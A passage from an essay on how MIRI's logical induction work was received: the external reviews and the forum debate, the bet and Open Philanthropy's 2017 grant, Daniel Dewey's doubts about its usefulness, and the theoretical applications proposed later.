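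Those papers included two forerunners of *Logical Induction*, but not *Logical Induction* itself. One was *Inductive Coherence*, which requires a reasoner to respect logical relations between sentences, and the other was about learning statistical patterns when feedback may arrive very late. Soares agreed that both were technically easy, and said that the main proof in the second had taken less than a week. Before the review, Soares had given the second paper an 8% chance of impressing outside reviewers and *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance. Soares thought the papers were valuable for showing that the obvious way to achieve either goal ruled out the other, which was one of the main insights behind logical induction. The reviewers had mostly judged how hard the proofs were, which is a poor measure of whether someone has found the right problem.

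A sceptical commenter on the EA Forum thought that if Dewey and Christiano remained unconvinced by MIRI's work, weak research was a likelier explanation than poor communication. Dewey, who ran the funder's programme on AI risk, had spent over 100 hours trying to understand the work, and Christiano, who knew it well, had also taken part. Outside signs of good research, such as academic endorsements, collaborations and interest from industry, were also scarce. The commenter found the excitement about logical induction promising but noted that the people blogging about it already had links to MIRI. Soares replied that MIRI had never worked with one of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, though they were on good terms.

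The commenter had also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, intending to cover about half of its budget. The commenter lost the bet, and Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the larger grant. It had by then made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name but described as generally regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, though it had become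 more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. The grant and the lost bet both depended heavily on this one review, so the grant does not show that experts had come to agree about the criterion, and the bet is not separate evidence.

### Will anyone use it?

Dewey had explained the doubts about usefulness in detail earlier in 2017. They applied to MIRI's whole programme of describing ideal reasoning and decision-making from first principles, which included work on logical uncertainty. Dewey estimated that a mature version of the programme would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe advanced AI if little other safety research took place, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives.

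Dewey knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design or repair one. The closest precedents were Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, an idealised agent based on it. Neither seemed to apply to real systems, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work. Dewey also expected advanced AI to resemble existing machine learning, and thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways people approve of. Soares answered that any system reasoning about the physical world faces both logical and empirical uncertainty. Bayesian theory helps machine learning researchers understand their methods, and a good theory of logical uncertainty could help in a similar way.

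Dewey's expectation about machine learning has held up well. The AI that proved theorems about logical inductors in 2026 is a language model that learned mathematics through training and contains no logical inductor. Soares's argument does not require one, because a theory can help people understand a system even if nobody used the theory to build it. Some supporters go further and expect practical systems to satisfy the criterion closely enough that many of its theorems will apply to them. That is hard to assess because the original criterion is compatible with any finite record of prices, and so provides no measure of how close a system comes to satisfying it.

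The uses that people now propose are mostly theoretical. Levine suggests that an AI agent dealing with an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to estimate how likely the program is to cooperate before a proof is available. The criterion would not guarantee a sensible estimate in any single encounter, and an agent limited to polynomial time could not satisfy it. The post *what comes with cheap math* instead uses logical inductors as a model of people and AI systems that both improve over time, to study when the people would be justified in trusting the AI. The self-trust theorem does not answer this, because it gives an inductor no reason to defer to a different one. By the post's own account, its model leaves out a good deal, including self-fulfilling predictions and agents that need to choose as if they had not yet done a calculation.
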